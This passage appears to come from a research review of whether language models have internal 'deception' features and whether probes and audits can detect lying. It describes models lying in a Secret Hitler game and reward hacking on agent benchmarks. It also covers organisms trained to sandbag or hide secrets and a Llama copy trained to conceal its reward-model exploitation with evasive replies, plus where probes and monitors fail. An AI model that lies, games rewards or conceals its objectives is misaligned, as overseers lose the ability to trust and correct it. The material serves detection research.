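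Shared activity may also explain why Templeton and colleagues usually had to steer features beyond their natural range. They changed only one feature at a time, but they suspect that a feature is normally active along with several others of related meaning.

### When angles and shared activity come apart

Features that are active together often lie close together, and Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, offer an explanation. They trained small autoencoders on Wikipedia text, with an input that records which of 10,000 words occur in a passage. The autoencoder must squeeze this list into fewer dimensions and then recover it, using

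f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if word *i* is present and 0 if not, and the sum runs over all the other words. The sum is the interference from those words, and it can help when words tend to occur together. In invented numbers, suppose "Christmas" has ‖w‖² = 0.7, a dot product of 0.3 with "December" and an offset of −0.3. A passage with only "Christmas" gives it a value of 0.4. If "December" is present too, the value rises to 0.7, which is closer to the correct answer of 1. A passage with only "December" gives 0, so there is no false alarm.

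Training can make use of small angles between words that often occur together. In Prieto and colleagues' experiments, words formed clear clusters by topic when the model had 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but came back when training also penalised large weights. If language models work similarly, features for secrecy, disguise and betrayal could lie close together because spy stories contain all three, so their closeness wouldn't show that the model treats them as one kind of act.

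In the same experiments, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular as the autoencoder got more dimensions, although January and February still occurred in the same passages as often as before. Features can therefore share a theme and be active together even when their directions are nearly perpendicular.

Prieto and colleagues tested the opposite case by training a small network to state where one American city lies relative to another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once in the data, so no two cities occurred together more often than any others. The network still learned something like a map, in which nearby cities have similar coordinates, because the task required the cities' positions. A simple probe recovered the coordinates of cities left out of the probe's training, explaining 98% of their variance.

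These are toy networks, and neither experiment involved deception. A small study of a real language model found a similar mismatch. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) grouped features of GPT-2 small by which tokens tend to appear together near their strong activations. This method found families, such as code templates and heavy punctuation, that grouping by cosine similarity missed. It scored 0.516 on the paper's purity measure for alphabetic patterns, while the cosine method scored 0. This is only indirect evidence, because the study used artificial texts and compared the tokens surrounding the activations, not whether the features were active together.

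### Causal links in Qwen3-4B

Lim and colleagues looked for links in which one feature helps to activate another. Their tool is an *attribution graph*, which records, for a single prompt, how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. The direct contribution of feature *i* to the input of a later feature *j* on the same token is roughly

fᵢ (wᵢ · eⱼ)

where wᵢ is the direction that the earlier feature adds to the residual stream and eⱼ is the list of encoder weights that the later one applies to it. The later feature's own direction, wⱼ, does not appear, so the angle between the two directions says little about the link.

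Causally linked features can also be rarely active together, because the link can be negative. Suppose a "password" feature has the direction (1, 0), and a later "answer freely" feature has the encoder weights (−1, 1) and the direction (0, 1). The first feature strongly suppresses the second, so they are rarely active together, and their directions are perpendicular. Conversely, features in the Claude neighbourhood maps cannot feed into each other, however similar their directions are, because they all come from the same layer.

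Lim and colleagues used 100 prompts that each told the model to keep a string secret. They counted how often each listed feature appeared and examined the links between the ten most common, keeping only links present in at least 30 prompts. The last column of this table follows from the layer numbers, because a feature can only feed into features in later layers.

| Feature label | Layer | Prompts in which it appears | Features among the ten that it feeds | Features among the ten in later layers |
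|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscuring information | 23 | 95 | 6 | 6 |
| Negation and inability | 23 | 91 | 0 | 6 |
| Secrets/confidentiality | 8 | 86 | 6 | 8 |
| Hide/hidden | 26 | 78 | 0 | 2 |
| Hiding or concealing | 7 | 63 | 3 | 9 |
| Data privacy | 29 | 63 | 1 | 1 |
| Masking or delays | 26 | 60 | 0 | 2 |
| Data privacy/secrets | 31 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Darkness and secrecy | 26 | 56 | 0 | 2 |
| Negation | 24 | 55 | 0 | 5 |

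"Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality" have six outgoing links each, the most of the ten features. Lim and colleagues compare this with an average of 1.6 for all ten, but that average includes these two. The other eight average only 0.5. Some of this gap is inevitable, since a feature in layer 31 has no later feature among the ten to link to.

"Negation and inability" is a more informative comparison because it is in the same layer as "obscuring information" and the two appear together in at least 86 of the 100 prompts. Yet "obscuring information" feeds into all six later features, while "negation and inability" feeds into none of them often enough to pass the 30-prompt threshold. Two features can evidently appear in the same prompts without having the same causal role. They may not even be associated, since two unrelated features this common would also share about 86 prompts.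 All 100 prompts involve a secret, and Lim and colleagues don't give matching counts for prompts without one.

The study concludes that the ten features form a cluster because positive links connect them. But the features were found by following links from words about secrecy, so some connection between them was to be expected. A stronger test would have started with features chosen for their labels or activity and checked whether they had more links than other features that are active just as often. The study doesn't report cosine similarities between the features, so it doesn't show whether they also lie close together.

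Lim and colleagues then steered the features. In the formula as printed, turning a feature up adds five times its current strength and turning it down subtracts five times its current strength, so a strength of 2 becomes 12 or −8. Turning a feature down therefore pushes it well below zero, to values it never takes on its own. They scored an answer as deceptive if it didn't contain the secret string.

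Turning down all ten features made the model disclose the string in every case where it had withheld it, and so did turning down only the two central features. For comparison, Lim and colleagues turned down each of the 28 pairs of the other eight features, which led to disclosure in 45.8% of those cases on average. The two central features seem to matter more than the rest, but the withholding was easy to disrupt, since turning down an average pair of the others this strongly ended it almost half the time.

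Turning features up was much less effective. Turning up the two central features changed 17.3% of the disclosing answers into withholding ones, compared with 3.7% for the control pairs. Turning up all ten changed 21%. Some of these may not be refusals, because an incoherent answer also lacks the string and therefore counts as deceptive.

Turning up the ten features also made the model disclose the string in half of the cases where it had been withholding it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the features simply control how much the model conceals. Perhaps a large change in either direction interferes with the instruction to keep the secret, and the model answers the user's question instead. Lim and colleagues tried only one steering strength, so they cannot tell whether a smaller increase would have had the expected effect.

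The statistics also look weaker than reported. Lim and colleagues give p < 0.001 for the two central features, but that pair only ranked first out of 29, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The 28 other pairs also overlap, since each feature belongs to seven of them. The steering test used to select the features apparently took its prompts from the same set as the evaluation.

The study is still the most direct evidence that features with related labels can act together. Together, they help the model keep a secret when instructed to, which is often what an operator wants. The experiment used one small model and involved no false statements and no characters, so it provides little evidence about whether the same features would take part in a lie.

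### A test across lying, cover stories, roleplay and omission

No study seems to have compared the features for lying, cover stories, personas and hedged omission in one model, whether by the angles between them, how often they are active together or how they affect one another. Such a study would need scenarios that differ in which of these the model does, but in little else. For example, a guest might ask a hotel's booking assistant about the pool, which the assistant knows is closed for repairs. The assistant could lie that the pool is open, or claim as a cover story to be a human receptionist called Anna. It could also adopt Anna as a persona in a game the guest has asked for, or say truthfully that the hotel has a lovely heated pool but omit the closure.

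Researchers would write many such situations, each with an honest version in nearly the same words. They would also write each one as a film scene and as a complaint about someone else's conduct, to separate the act from the genre. They would choose features for each act using half of the situations, then use the other half to measure which features are active together, calculating φ separately for assistant replies, film scenes and complaints. They would compare the cosines between the chosen features with those between random features from the same autoencoder that are active about as often.

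Removing the features for one act and checking whether the other three change would test for causal links. If removing the lying features also stopped the assistant from posing as a human but didn't affect the game with Anna, then lies and cover stories would share some mechanism that roleplay doesn't need. If each removal affected only its own act, while features for all four acts were active together in film scenes, the apparent cluster would mostly reflect the subject matter of films.

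## Whether deception features fire when a model lies

The Qwen model in Lim and colleagues' study could keep its secret without saying anything false, whereas the team game that DeLeeuw and colleagues used requires an outright lie.

### A lie in a party game

The researchers based the game on Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret teams. Three players are Liberals, one is a Fascist and one is the Fascist Leader. The Fascist team wins at once if the others elect the Leader president. The researchers wrote a transcript of the first five rounds and part of the sixth, gave each model the role of Fascist Leader, and stopped just before its speech. One player has asked the model whether it is Fascist or Liberal and will treat silence as an admission, and another wants a direct answer. This leaves the model little choice but to confess and probably lose, or to claim to be a Liberal.

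The prompt strongly encourages lying. It opens with an order to play "RUTHLESSLY TO WIN". The rules call for honest speeches, but nobody can detect a lie and the next president can pardon it. DeLeeuw and colleagues therefore accept that their results don't show that models lie spontaneously.

All 38 models, tested in 2 to 30 trials each, lied at least once. This standard is easy to meet with many trials, since a model that lies only 10% of the time has a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 lied every time. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, two lies in ten trials, but this figure is hard to interpret because, according to a note elsewhere in the paper, only two of the ten Grok trials survived an account closure. The lying didn't depend on politics, since all six models tested on a version with snails and slugs also lied. In a version with teams called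 Truthers and Liars, Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted that it was a Liar.

Some models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that it was the Fascist Leader, that nobody could verify its answer, and that claiming to be a Liberal was the best strategy. In that case, at least, the model hadn't simply lost track of its role.

The researchers then looked at features of Google's Gemma 2, using public autoencoders and their automatic labels. Four features were inactive in most of the lies: "deception and betrayal" (feature 14971), "deception and manipulation" (6442), "falsehoods in political speech" (1741) and "misinformation in news contexts" (10248). Only "secrecy in interactions" (5665) was reliably active. The game is about secret roles, so this feature would probably have been active even if the model had confessed.

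The paper gives no activation strengths and no count of the transcripts checked, so "mostly inactive" is only an impression. It also lacks the obvious control, a model that really is a Liberal and truthfully claims to be one. An appendix describes features 14971 and 1741 as "consistently flagged", which seems to contradict the main text, though it may only mean that they kept turning up in keyword searches. The appendix also mentions a switch to an autoencoder for the chat version of the model, but doesn't make clear which results came from which autoencoder. This matters because feature numbers don't carry over between autoencoders.

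### Turning the features down

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lie by steering. They used the snail version of the game with Llama 3.3 70B and Goodfire's online dashboard, where −1 suppresses a feature completely and +1 turns it up to the maximum. They adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, lying, scheming, identity and similar topics, but the model, secretly the leader of the Slugs, kept claiming to be a Snail. Setting the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to −1 or +1 did not change whether it lied. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the dashboard could evidently change the output.

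There were three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but left the text barely coherent. Turning up a feature for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that resembled public apologies more than moves in a game. Turning up a feature for "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly. Changing identity features often broke the output, producing phrases such as "I am is".

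This evidence against deception features is weaker than it looks. Suppressing a feature that is inactive during a lie should change very little, and the study doesn't report how active the Llama features were before steering. The researchers also chose the features by their labels, whereas Lim and colleagues chose theirs partly by their effect on the answer, and turning those down did change the behavior. DeLeeuw and colleagues raise the possibility that a model can't lose deception without also losing the ability to play the game, in which case the incoherent runs may have steered the right features.

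### Wrong labels or only a game?

The features may have been inactive because their labels are wrong. The passages used to label a feature "deception and betrayal" could have been mainly stories about betrayal. Such a feature might respond to a narrator describing treachery but not to a character claiming to be a Liberal.

Another explanation is that the labels are right but the model treats the scene as a game. The person who wrote the prompt assigned the role and knows the truth, and the rules describe the other players as simulated. By the definitions used here, this is roleplay, and nobody real is deceived. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem with their roleplay data in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. A model might represent that it is playing someone who would deny a fact, rather than that it is lying.

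The wrong-label explanation seems more likely. Many deception features respond most strongly to fiction, so a correctly labelled one should also respond to a deceitful character in a game. The four Gemma features were also inactive in selected examples from an earlier experiment, in which an AI stock trader hides insider trading from its managers. That scenario is invented, but the prompt doesn't present it as a game.

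There may also be no single feature that corresponds to the lie. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to recognize deceptive arguments, removed its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this. They found about 20 usable directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in some larger models. If lies in the game are spread out like this, suppressing one direction would leave most of the information in place. However, the deceptive arguments defended wrong answers to factual questions, so some of the directions may track wrongness or a style of arguing instead of deception.

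An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the answer the same and changing the situation. Suppose a home buyer asks an assistant whether it works for the seller, and it replies "No, I only work for buyers." The reply could be true or false, and it could come up in an ordinary conversation or in a game that the user has proposed. The same words could also appear in a news story about a dishonest estate agent. Researchers would measure each feature on the tokens of the reply:

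| What the feature tracks | False reply, ordinary conversation | False reply, game | True reply, game | News story about a liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own false claims, including in games | high | high | low | low |
| The model's lies, but not roleplay | high | low | low | low |
| Deceit by anyone | high | high | low | high |
| Words and themes associated with deceit | low | high | high | high |
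| Something unrelated | low | low | low | low |

If the Gemma features matched the second row, the game explanation would be right. If they matched the fourth or fifth row, the labels would be wrong. The researchers should then search all the features for ones that match one of the first three rows, and check any matches on new scenarios.

### The insider-trading test

DeLeeuw and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they ignored the labels. They combined phrases from the earlier stock-trader experiment into 149 prompts and gave these to a compressed Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They classified a response as engagement if the model carried out the illegal trade, as helpful if it found the trade without carrying it out, and as refusal otherwise. Most responses were refusals. For each of about 65,000 features, they then computed

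difference = |mean activity for engagement − mean activity for refusal|

and looked at the features with the largest values. They also drew maps with t-SNE, a program similar to UMAP, and engagement and refusal formed separate groups. This worked with Goodfire's autoencoders for both an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

The paper names four of the smaller model's top features, labelled "quantity fields in structured data", "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". None concerns honesty. A response that buys shares presumably contains an order with a quantity, while a refusal is more likely to mention the law, so a feature that detects trading orders could separate the two without representing right or wrong. The study classified responses from the 70-billion-parameter model, so the 8-billion-parameter model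 was apparently processing text from the larger model's run. Since its features also separated the groups, much of the difference probably lies in the text itself.

The analysis also has no held-out test. With 65,000 features and 149 prompts, some large differences will arise by chance, and ranking by raw difference favors features that generally have large values.

More fundamentally, making an illegal trade is different from lying about it. In the original experiment, the deception came afterwards, when the trader reported to its managers. A better test would take only the runs in which the model made the trade, and compare those where it then admitted using inside information with those where it denied it. The topic and the trade would be the same in both groups, so trading features could no longer explain any difference between them.

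### Probes trained on lies

Probes don't depend on feature labels. A widely used one comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes how it works and reports an attempt to reproduce its results. The training texts pair statements of fact with an instruction either to be honest or to deceive, and omit the last five words of each statement. The probe learns to distinguish the two kinds of instruction from activations at one layer. Because the statements are cut short, it may learn mostly whether the model has been told to deceive. The probe judges a new reply by averaging its score over the reply's tokens and comparing the result with a cutoff meant to flag only 1% of ordinary honest replies.

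Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the cutoff at the 99th percentile of individual token scores across all the honest replies, when it should have averaged the scores within each reply and used the 99th percentile of those averages. With the correct cutoff, the share of deceptive replies caught on the Roleplaying test set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

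An invented example shows how pooling can have this effect. Suppose that 98 of 100 honest replies have 200 tokens each, all scoring about 0.1, and the other two have five tokens each, all scoring 0.9. The two short replies contribute only 10 of the 19,610 tokens, so the pooled cutoff is about 0.1, and a lie that scores 0.5 is caught. If each reply is averaged first, the cutoff rises to 0.9 and the same lie is missed.

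Later benchmarks were harder. *Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar and colleagues, includes models told to lie and models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that existing detectors were close to chance in many of its settings. Some of these failures may be due to the benchmark. In one part, a model counts as lying if it answers a question about dangerous knowledge correctly in a harmless context but incorrectly in a harmful one. Cooney and colleagues had another model recheck Llama 3.3 70B's answers, and it disagreed with 34% of the answer labels for supposed lies and 13% of those for honest replies.

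Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute therefore built tests with better evidence of what the model believes. In the first, instructions led 31 models to lie about trivia, and the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. For the second, they trained 13 model organisms to hide something, such as that they assume the user is a woman or deliberately do badly on mathematics questions in English. The organisms discuss the secret in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. Those trained to assume the user is a woman, called Gender Secret, also acted on that belief in new situations, for example by choosing feminine word forms in a French translation.

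The study measures balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, and AUROC, which is the probability that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer. For both measures, 0.5 is chance. The table gives the median balanced accuracy and the AUROC for three detectors:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
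|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first two detectors still pick up some information about trained lies, since their AUROC is well above 0.5. Part of the problem is the cutoff. If lies score higher than honest answers but almost all scores fall below the cutoff, the detector labels nearly every answer honest, and its balanced accuracy is about 0.5. A fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had selected examples in which the secret was visible in that reasoning.

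A model's lies can be hard to detect even when it hasn't been trained to lie. When Cooney and colleagues told an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, the Goldowsky-Dill probe was still at chance, with an AUROC of 0.68, while the did-you-lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85. The first probe apparently doesn't generalize to this kind of secret at all, whereas the second has trouble only after the model has been retrained.

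Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on some of the same organisms. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, where the context alone usually shows whether an answer is false. Their most flexible probe reads six layers and many tokens. They then asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and scored both possible answers:

contrast = score if the model answers "Yes" − score if it answers "No"

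The contrast should be high if the model has lied, because "Yes" is then another lie and "No" is honest, and low if the model was honest. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as a suspicious topic, cancels out.

The researchers tested seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and one of their own. For each, the probe had to distinguish false denials of the organism's secret goal from true denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender organisms, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately does badly at mathematics. In the most direct comparison, two organisms denied the same goal, one falsely and one truthfully, and the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. The researchers had removed the written reasoning, so the difference could not come from the visible text.

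The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Hollinsworth and colleagues report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, so their median of 0.908 should be compared with the did-you-lie probe's AUROC of 0.75. The improvement is still large, and more varied training data, more layers and the contrast score may all have contributed. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only lies that a monitor could recognize from the reasoning, so they probably left out ambiguous cases. The safest conclusion is that models often represent that they are giving a false answer, even when detectors trained on narrower data fail to find it. It therefore seems more likely that the Gemma features were inactive because of a problem with those features than because lying leaves no trace in activations, though the models are different.

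A simple baseline did as well as the probes on the model organisms. It compared the probability the model gave to admitting the lie with the probability it gave to denying it, and reached a median AUROC of 0.913. Similarly, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that asking a censored Chinese model to classify its own answers was a strong way to detect untruthful ones.

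A probe's score depends on the model's state in the current conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model organism to steer paying customers, but not free users, towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. Their probe separated the false denials to paying customers from honest ones almost perfectly. When the model denied the same goal to free users, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the character the model presents to free users doesn't "believe" it has the goal. The denial may also be true, because training kept the model's behavior towards free users close to the original. Either way, a low score in one setting is weak evidence about whether the model is honest in another.

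The probes aren't meant to catch evasive answers that are literally true.

### Fiction, games and talk about deceit

Most of these probes treat a lie told in character as a lie. Cooney and colleagues included roleplay in their trivia prompts, and they concede that a model playing a part may sincerely adopt the false belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues included deception games in their training data, along with conversations in which the assistant had behaved disreputably. A probe trained this way should respond to the Fascist Leader's claim to be a Liberal, but its training does not teach it to distinguish that claim from a lie to a real user.

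Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, so these detectors were not activation probes. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to roleplay. This fits the idea that models represent a character's false claim differently from their own, but transfer generally followed surface similarity, which could explain the result just as well.

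Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes on Gemma 3 models failed when the style of the text changed. A probe trained on one style had apparently learned something about how the deceptive examples were written. Adding more styles to the training data brought the average AUROC on unseen styles back to about 0.98.

These studies mainly compare lies with honest answers, so they don't show how often the probes respond to text that is only about deception, such as a novel about a con artist or an accurate summary of a fraud trial. A false-alarm rate of 1% on ordinary requests doesn't measure this, because such requests rarely involve deceit. The contrast score should help, since a story about fraud would probably raise the scores for "Yes" and "No" alike, but researchers would have to test this on honest replies that contain many words about lying.

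### Cheating is not yet lying

Research on *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a flawed score instead of doing the intended task, provides clearer evidence that a feature can respond to mere discussion of a behavior. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire found a direction that accompanies reward hacking by taking the difference between average activations on simple, artificial code examples. To check what the direction represented, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design processors to do well on speed tests, and another described an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information in its pictures.

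Goodfire treats these passages as evidence that the direction represents a real concept rather than an artifact of the code examples. The passages support this, but in both of them someone is describing another party's cheating. The direction is therefore active even when a text only discusses cheating, so a high reading alone isn't enough to conclude that the model is cheating.

Goodfire reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three benchmarks for AI agents. Its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently. Goodfire also trained probes to detect the behavior, and says they catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the written reasoning. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent replication would be particularly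 useful.

Even a perfect detector of reward hacking would not reliably detect lies, because an agent can cheat without lying. For example, it might copy a solution and openly admit it. It would be lying as well as cheating if it claimed to have worked out the solution itself. Goodfire associates the signal with avoiding detection as well as with cheating, so the signal may partly track concealment, but cheating and concealment usually occur together in such runs. Researchers could separate cheating from lying by having agents that cheated and agents that didn't give both true and false accounts of their work. The most informative case would be an agent that solved the problem honestly but falsely confesses to copying the answer, because a signal for lying should be high there and a signal for cheating should not.

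## Evasive answers and omission in a model trained to hide its objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in its training signal and to hide that it was doing so. This model organism provides the closest evidence on evasive replies. Outsiders can't inspect its weights, but in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) replicated it on Llama 3.3 70B and released the resulting model and its training data.

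### The secret and how the model learned it

Companies often train assistants with a *reward model*, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. A biased reward model gives high scores to answers people don't want, and the assistant can learn to exploit those biases. The model organism's first training stage used synthetic documents describing 52 such biases. According to these documents, for example, reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate and health advice lower if it sends people to a doctor.

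In the second stage, the Llama copy learned to act on the biases. Sheshadri and colleagues sampled six answers to each prompt, four of them under an instruction to maximise the reward model's score. They counted the biases each answer exploited and paired the two answers that exploited the most with the two that exploited the fewest. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the model more likely to give the bias-exploiting answer in each pair relative to the other. The model also came to exploit five biases left out of this stage more often. This suggests that it learned something more general than a list of habits, although the first-stage documents had described those five as well.

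The third stage trained the model to conceal its objective. Claude played an interrogator who tried to make the model reveal the objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues sampled replies with and without an instruction to hide it by lying, claiming ignorance, and giving harmless reasons for any quirk the user noticed. They then paired concealing replies with confessing ones and ran DPO again, with the concealing replies preferred. Afterwards the model almost never confessed to an automated interrogator.

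In one published conversation, a user asks why the model wrote a probability both as 3.5% and as odds of 1:28. Before the third stage, the model attributes this to a bias in the reward models used to train it. After that stage, it replies that it finds odds helpful and that this is "not a rule, but rather a flexible approach to communication". The later reply omits the reason given in the earlier one, which is concealment if the model still represents that reason. It is less clear whether the later reply also contains a lie, because even the earlier one denies that the model has explicit rules.

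### How auditors looked for the objective

Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate the original model in an auditing game. Their interpretability audit examined SAE features on the token that opens the assistant's turn, just before the model answers. The autoencoder's training data included the synthetic documents about biases, an advantage that outside auditors may lack.

AI agents later played the same game. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent found the hidden goal in 13% of its runs, and in 42% when an outer loop combined the findings of many parallel runs. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to winning. In one run, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed it. Anthropic used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates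 may be inflated.

For the Llama copy, Sheshadri and colleagues used Goodfire's public autoencoder, which had not been trained on the synthetic documents. They summed each feature's strength on the opening token across all the second-stage prompts and examined the 20 strongest features. One of these, feature 30277, was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether it was inserting a country's population, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. It was also active on the synthetic documents. In the original Llama, the feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including text about machine learning. An auditor searching for labels about deception would have missed it, because it relates to what the model was hiding rather than to concealment itself. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run a game with the copy, so they don't know whether the feature would have led anyone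 to the objective.

Results on related models are less encouraging. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to confess it. An auditing agent that could only chat with the models identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs. Giving the agent the strongest features from Goodfire's autoencoder helped little on any type of model. The best tool, which had another model write varied texts for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Agents often struggled to pick out the useful information in a tool's output, so the features may have contained information that the agent failed to use.

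### Forty-three features

These audits searched for what the model was hiding. The independent researcher James Hoffend instead searched for features that accompany concealment itself, and followed up that work in *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*. Both reports are blog posts, and no peer-reviewed study seems to have repeated the analysis.

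Hoffend took 3,573 pairs of replies from the data for the third training stage. Each pair had one concealing and one confessing reply to the same prompt. He ran every reply through the Llama copy, recorded the activations at layer 50, averaged them over the reply's tokens and passed the average through Goodfire's autoencoder, which has 65,536 features. He then compared each feature's mean strength in the two kinds of reply.

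To allow for chance differences among so many features, Hoffend used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of tests:

0.05 / 65,536 ≈ 7.6 × 10⁻⁷

Forty-three features passed, and he looked at the texts that most strongly activated two of them. Feature 6725 responds to generic self-description, such as a reply that begins "As an AI language model" and goes on to describe what the assistant is designed to do. Feature 53054 responds to praise for the question followed by general remarks that disclose nothing. Every sentence in such a reply can be true while the reply omits what the user asked about, so these two features come closest to measuring hedged omission.

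The differences are small, despite the very low p-values. The p-values and the number of replies imply a Cohen's *d* of about 0.27 for feature 6725 and 0.15 for feature 53054. If the strengths followed bell curves, the AUROCs would be about 0.58 and 0.54, so neither feature would be much use as a detector on its own.

### The model only read the replies

The study's main weakness is that Hoffend measured the model while it read finished replies, rather than while it answered a user. He gave it the replies as bare text, without the user's question or anything to mark the text as the assistant's own. The concealing replies were also written under an instruction to lie. A feature for polite boilerplate would give the same result as a feature for evasion, because an assistant with nothing to hide also thanks people for good questions and mentions that it is an AI.

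Hoffend's comparison with the original Llama addresses part of this problem. That model has no hidden objective, so any difference it shows between the two sets of replies must come from the text. For feature 53054, the difference in mean strength was 0.0200 in the original Llama and 0.0398 in the trained copy, so wording could account for about half of it. Wording could account for much less of the difference for feature 6725, which was 0.0015 in the original and 0.0122 in the trained copy. For feature 57634, which didn't pass the corrected threshold, the difference was larger in the original model (0.0283) than in the trained one (0.0171).

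Differences in reply length may also skew the comparison. In the conversation about odds, both replies open by praising the user, but the confessing one is more than twice as long. The praise therefore makes up a larger share of the concealing reply's average, so a feature for praise would look like a feature for concealment. It would help to compare replies of similar length and to include evasive-sounding replies that hide nothing.

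The effect disappeared when Hoffend included the whole conversation. He takes this to mean that the pattern is confined to the reply, but the method could also explain it. Both members of a pair then share most of their text, which dilutes any difference in the average. His post describes paired tests, which would remove what the two members share, but the code runs unpaired ones, which treat variation between conversations as noise. Hoffend acknowledges in the follow-up that paired tests would be more appropriate. The code also keeps only the first 512 tokens of each text. If the whole-conversation run used the same limit, it may have cut off many of the replies it was supposed to compare.

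Another control compared answers that exploit biases with answers that don't, using about 57,000 examples from the second training stage. The concealment features showed no difference between the two, so they don't simply mark whichever answer DPO preferred. But those examples contain few if any evasive replies, so this control can't show whether the features respond to evasion that hides something or to ordinary politeness.

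The count of 43 is also uncertain. Hoffend describes all 43 features as stronger in concealing replies, but his code counts differences in either direction, so some may be stronger in confessions. He also lists feature 4028 as significant, although its p-value of 4.47 × 10⁻⁶ is about six times the threshold.

Only 54 features had a p-value below 0.001, whereas 65,536 working tests would produce about 66 by chance. Most features were probably zero in every reply, so the correction was stricter than necessary. A likely reason for the zeros is that Hoffend averaged the activations before encoding them. If a feature's value before ReLU is 3 on one token and −0.5 on nine others, encoding each token separately gives an average strength of 0.3. Averaging first gives −0.15, which ReLU turns into zero, so this method can miss a feature that responds to a single evasive phrase.

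### The same replies at each training stage

In the follow-up, Hoffend ran the same replies through the version of the model saved after each training stage. The table combines his results for four features with the earlier results for the original Llama. A positive number means the feature was stronger in concealing replies.

| Feature | Original Llama | After reading about biases | After learning to exploit them | After learning to conceal |
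|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6725 (generic self-description) | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 53054 (praise, then deflection) | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The replies are identical in every column, so any change between columns must come from the model. This makes the comparison more informative than the original count. Feature 6725 fits Hoffend's conclusion that the deflection features emerge only after the stage that taught concealment, but feature 53054 already separated the replies in the original Llama. That separation disappeared in the first stage and came back in the third.

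Hoffend suggests that feature 33404 may be a crude early signal for hiding something. This seems unlikely, because the difference is largest after the first stage, when the model still readily confessed when questioned. The feature may also respond to something else in this model, because Goodfire trained the autoencoder on the original Llama, before the model was trained further.

The third stage also trained the model on these same pairs, so the larger differences in the last column may partly reflect its familiarity with the texts. To rule this out, Hoffend would need new replies, preferably ones the model writes itself while someone questions it.

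### Habits or an objective

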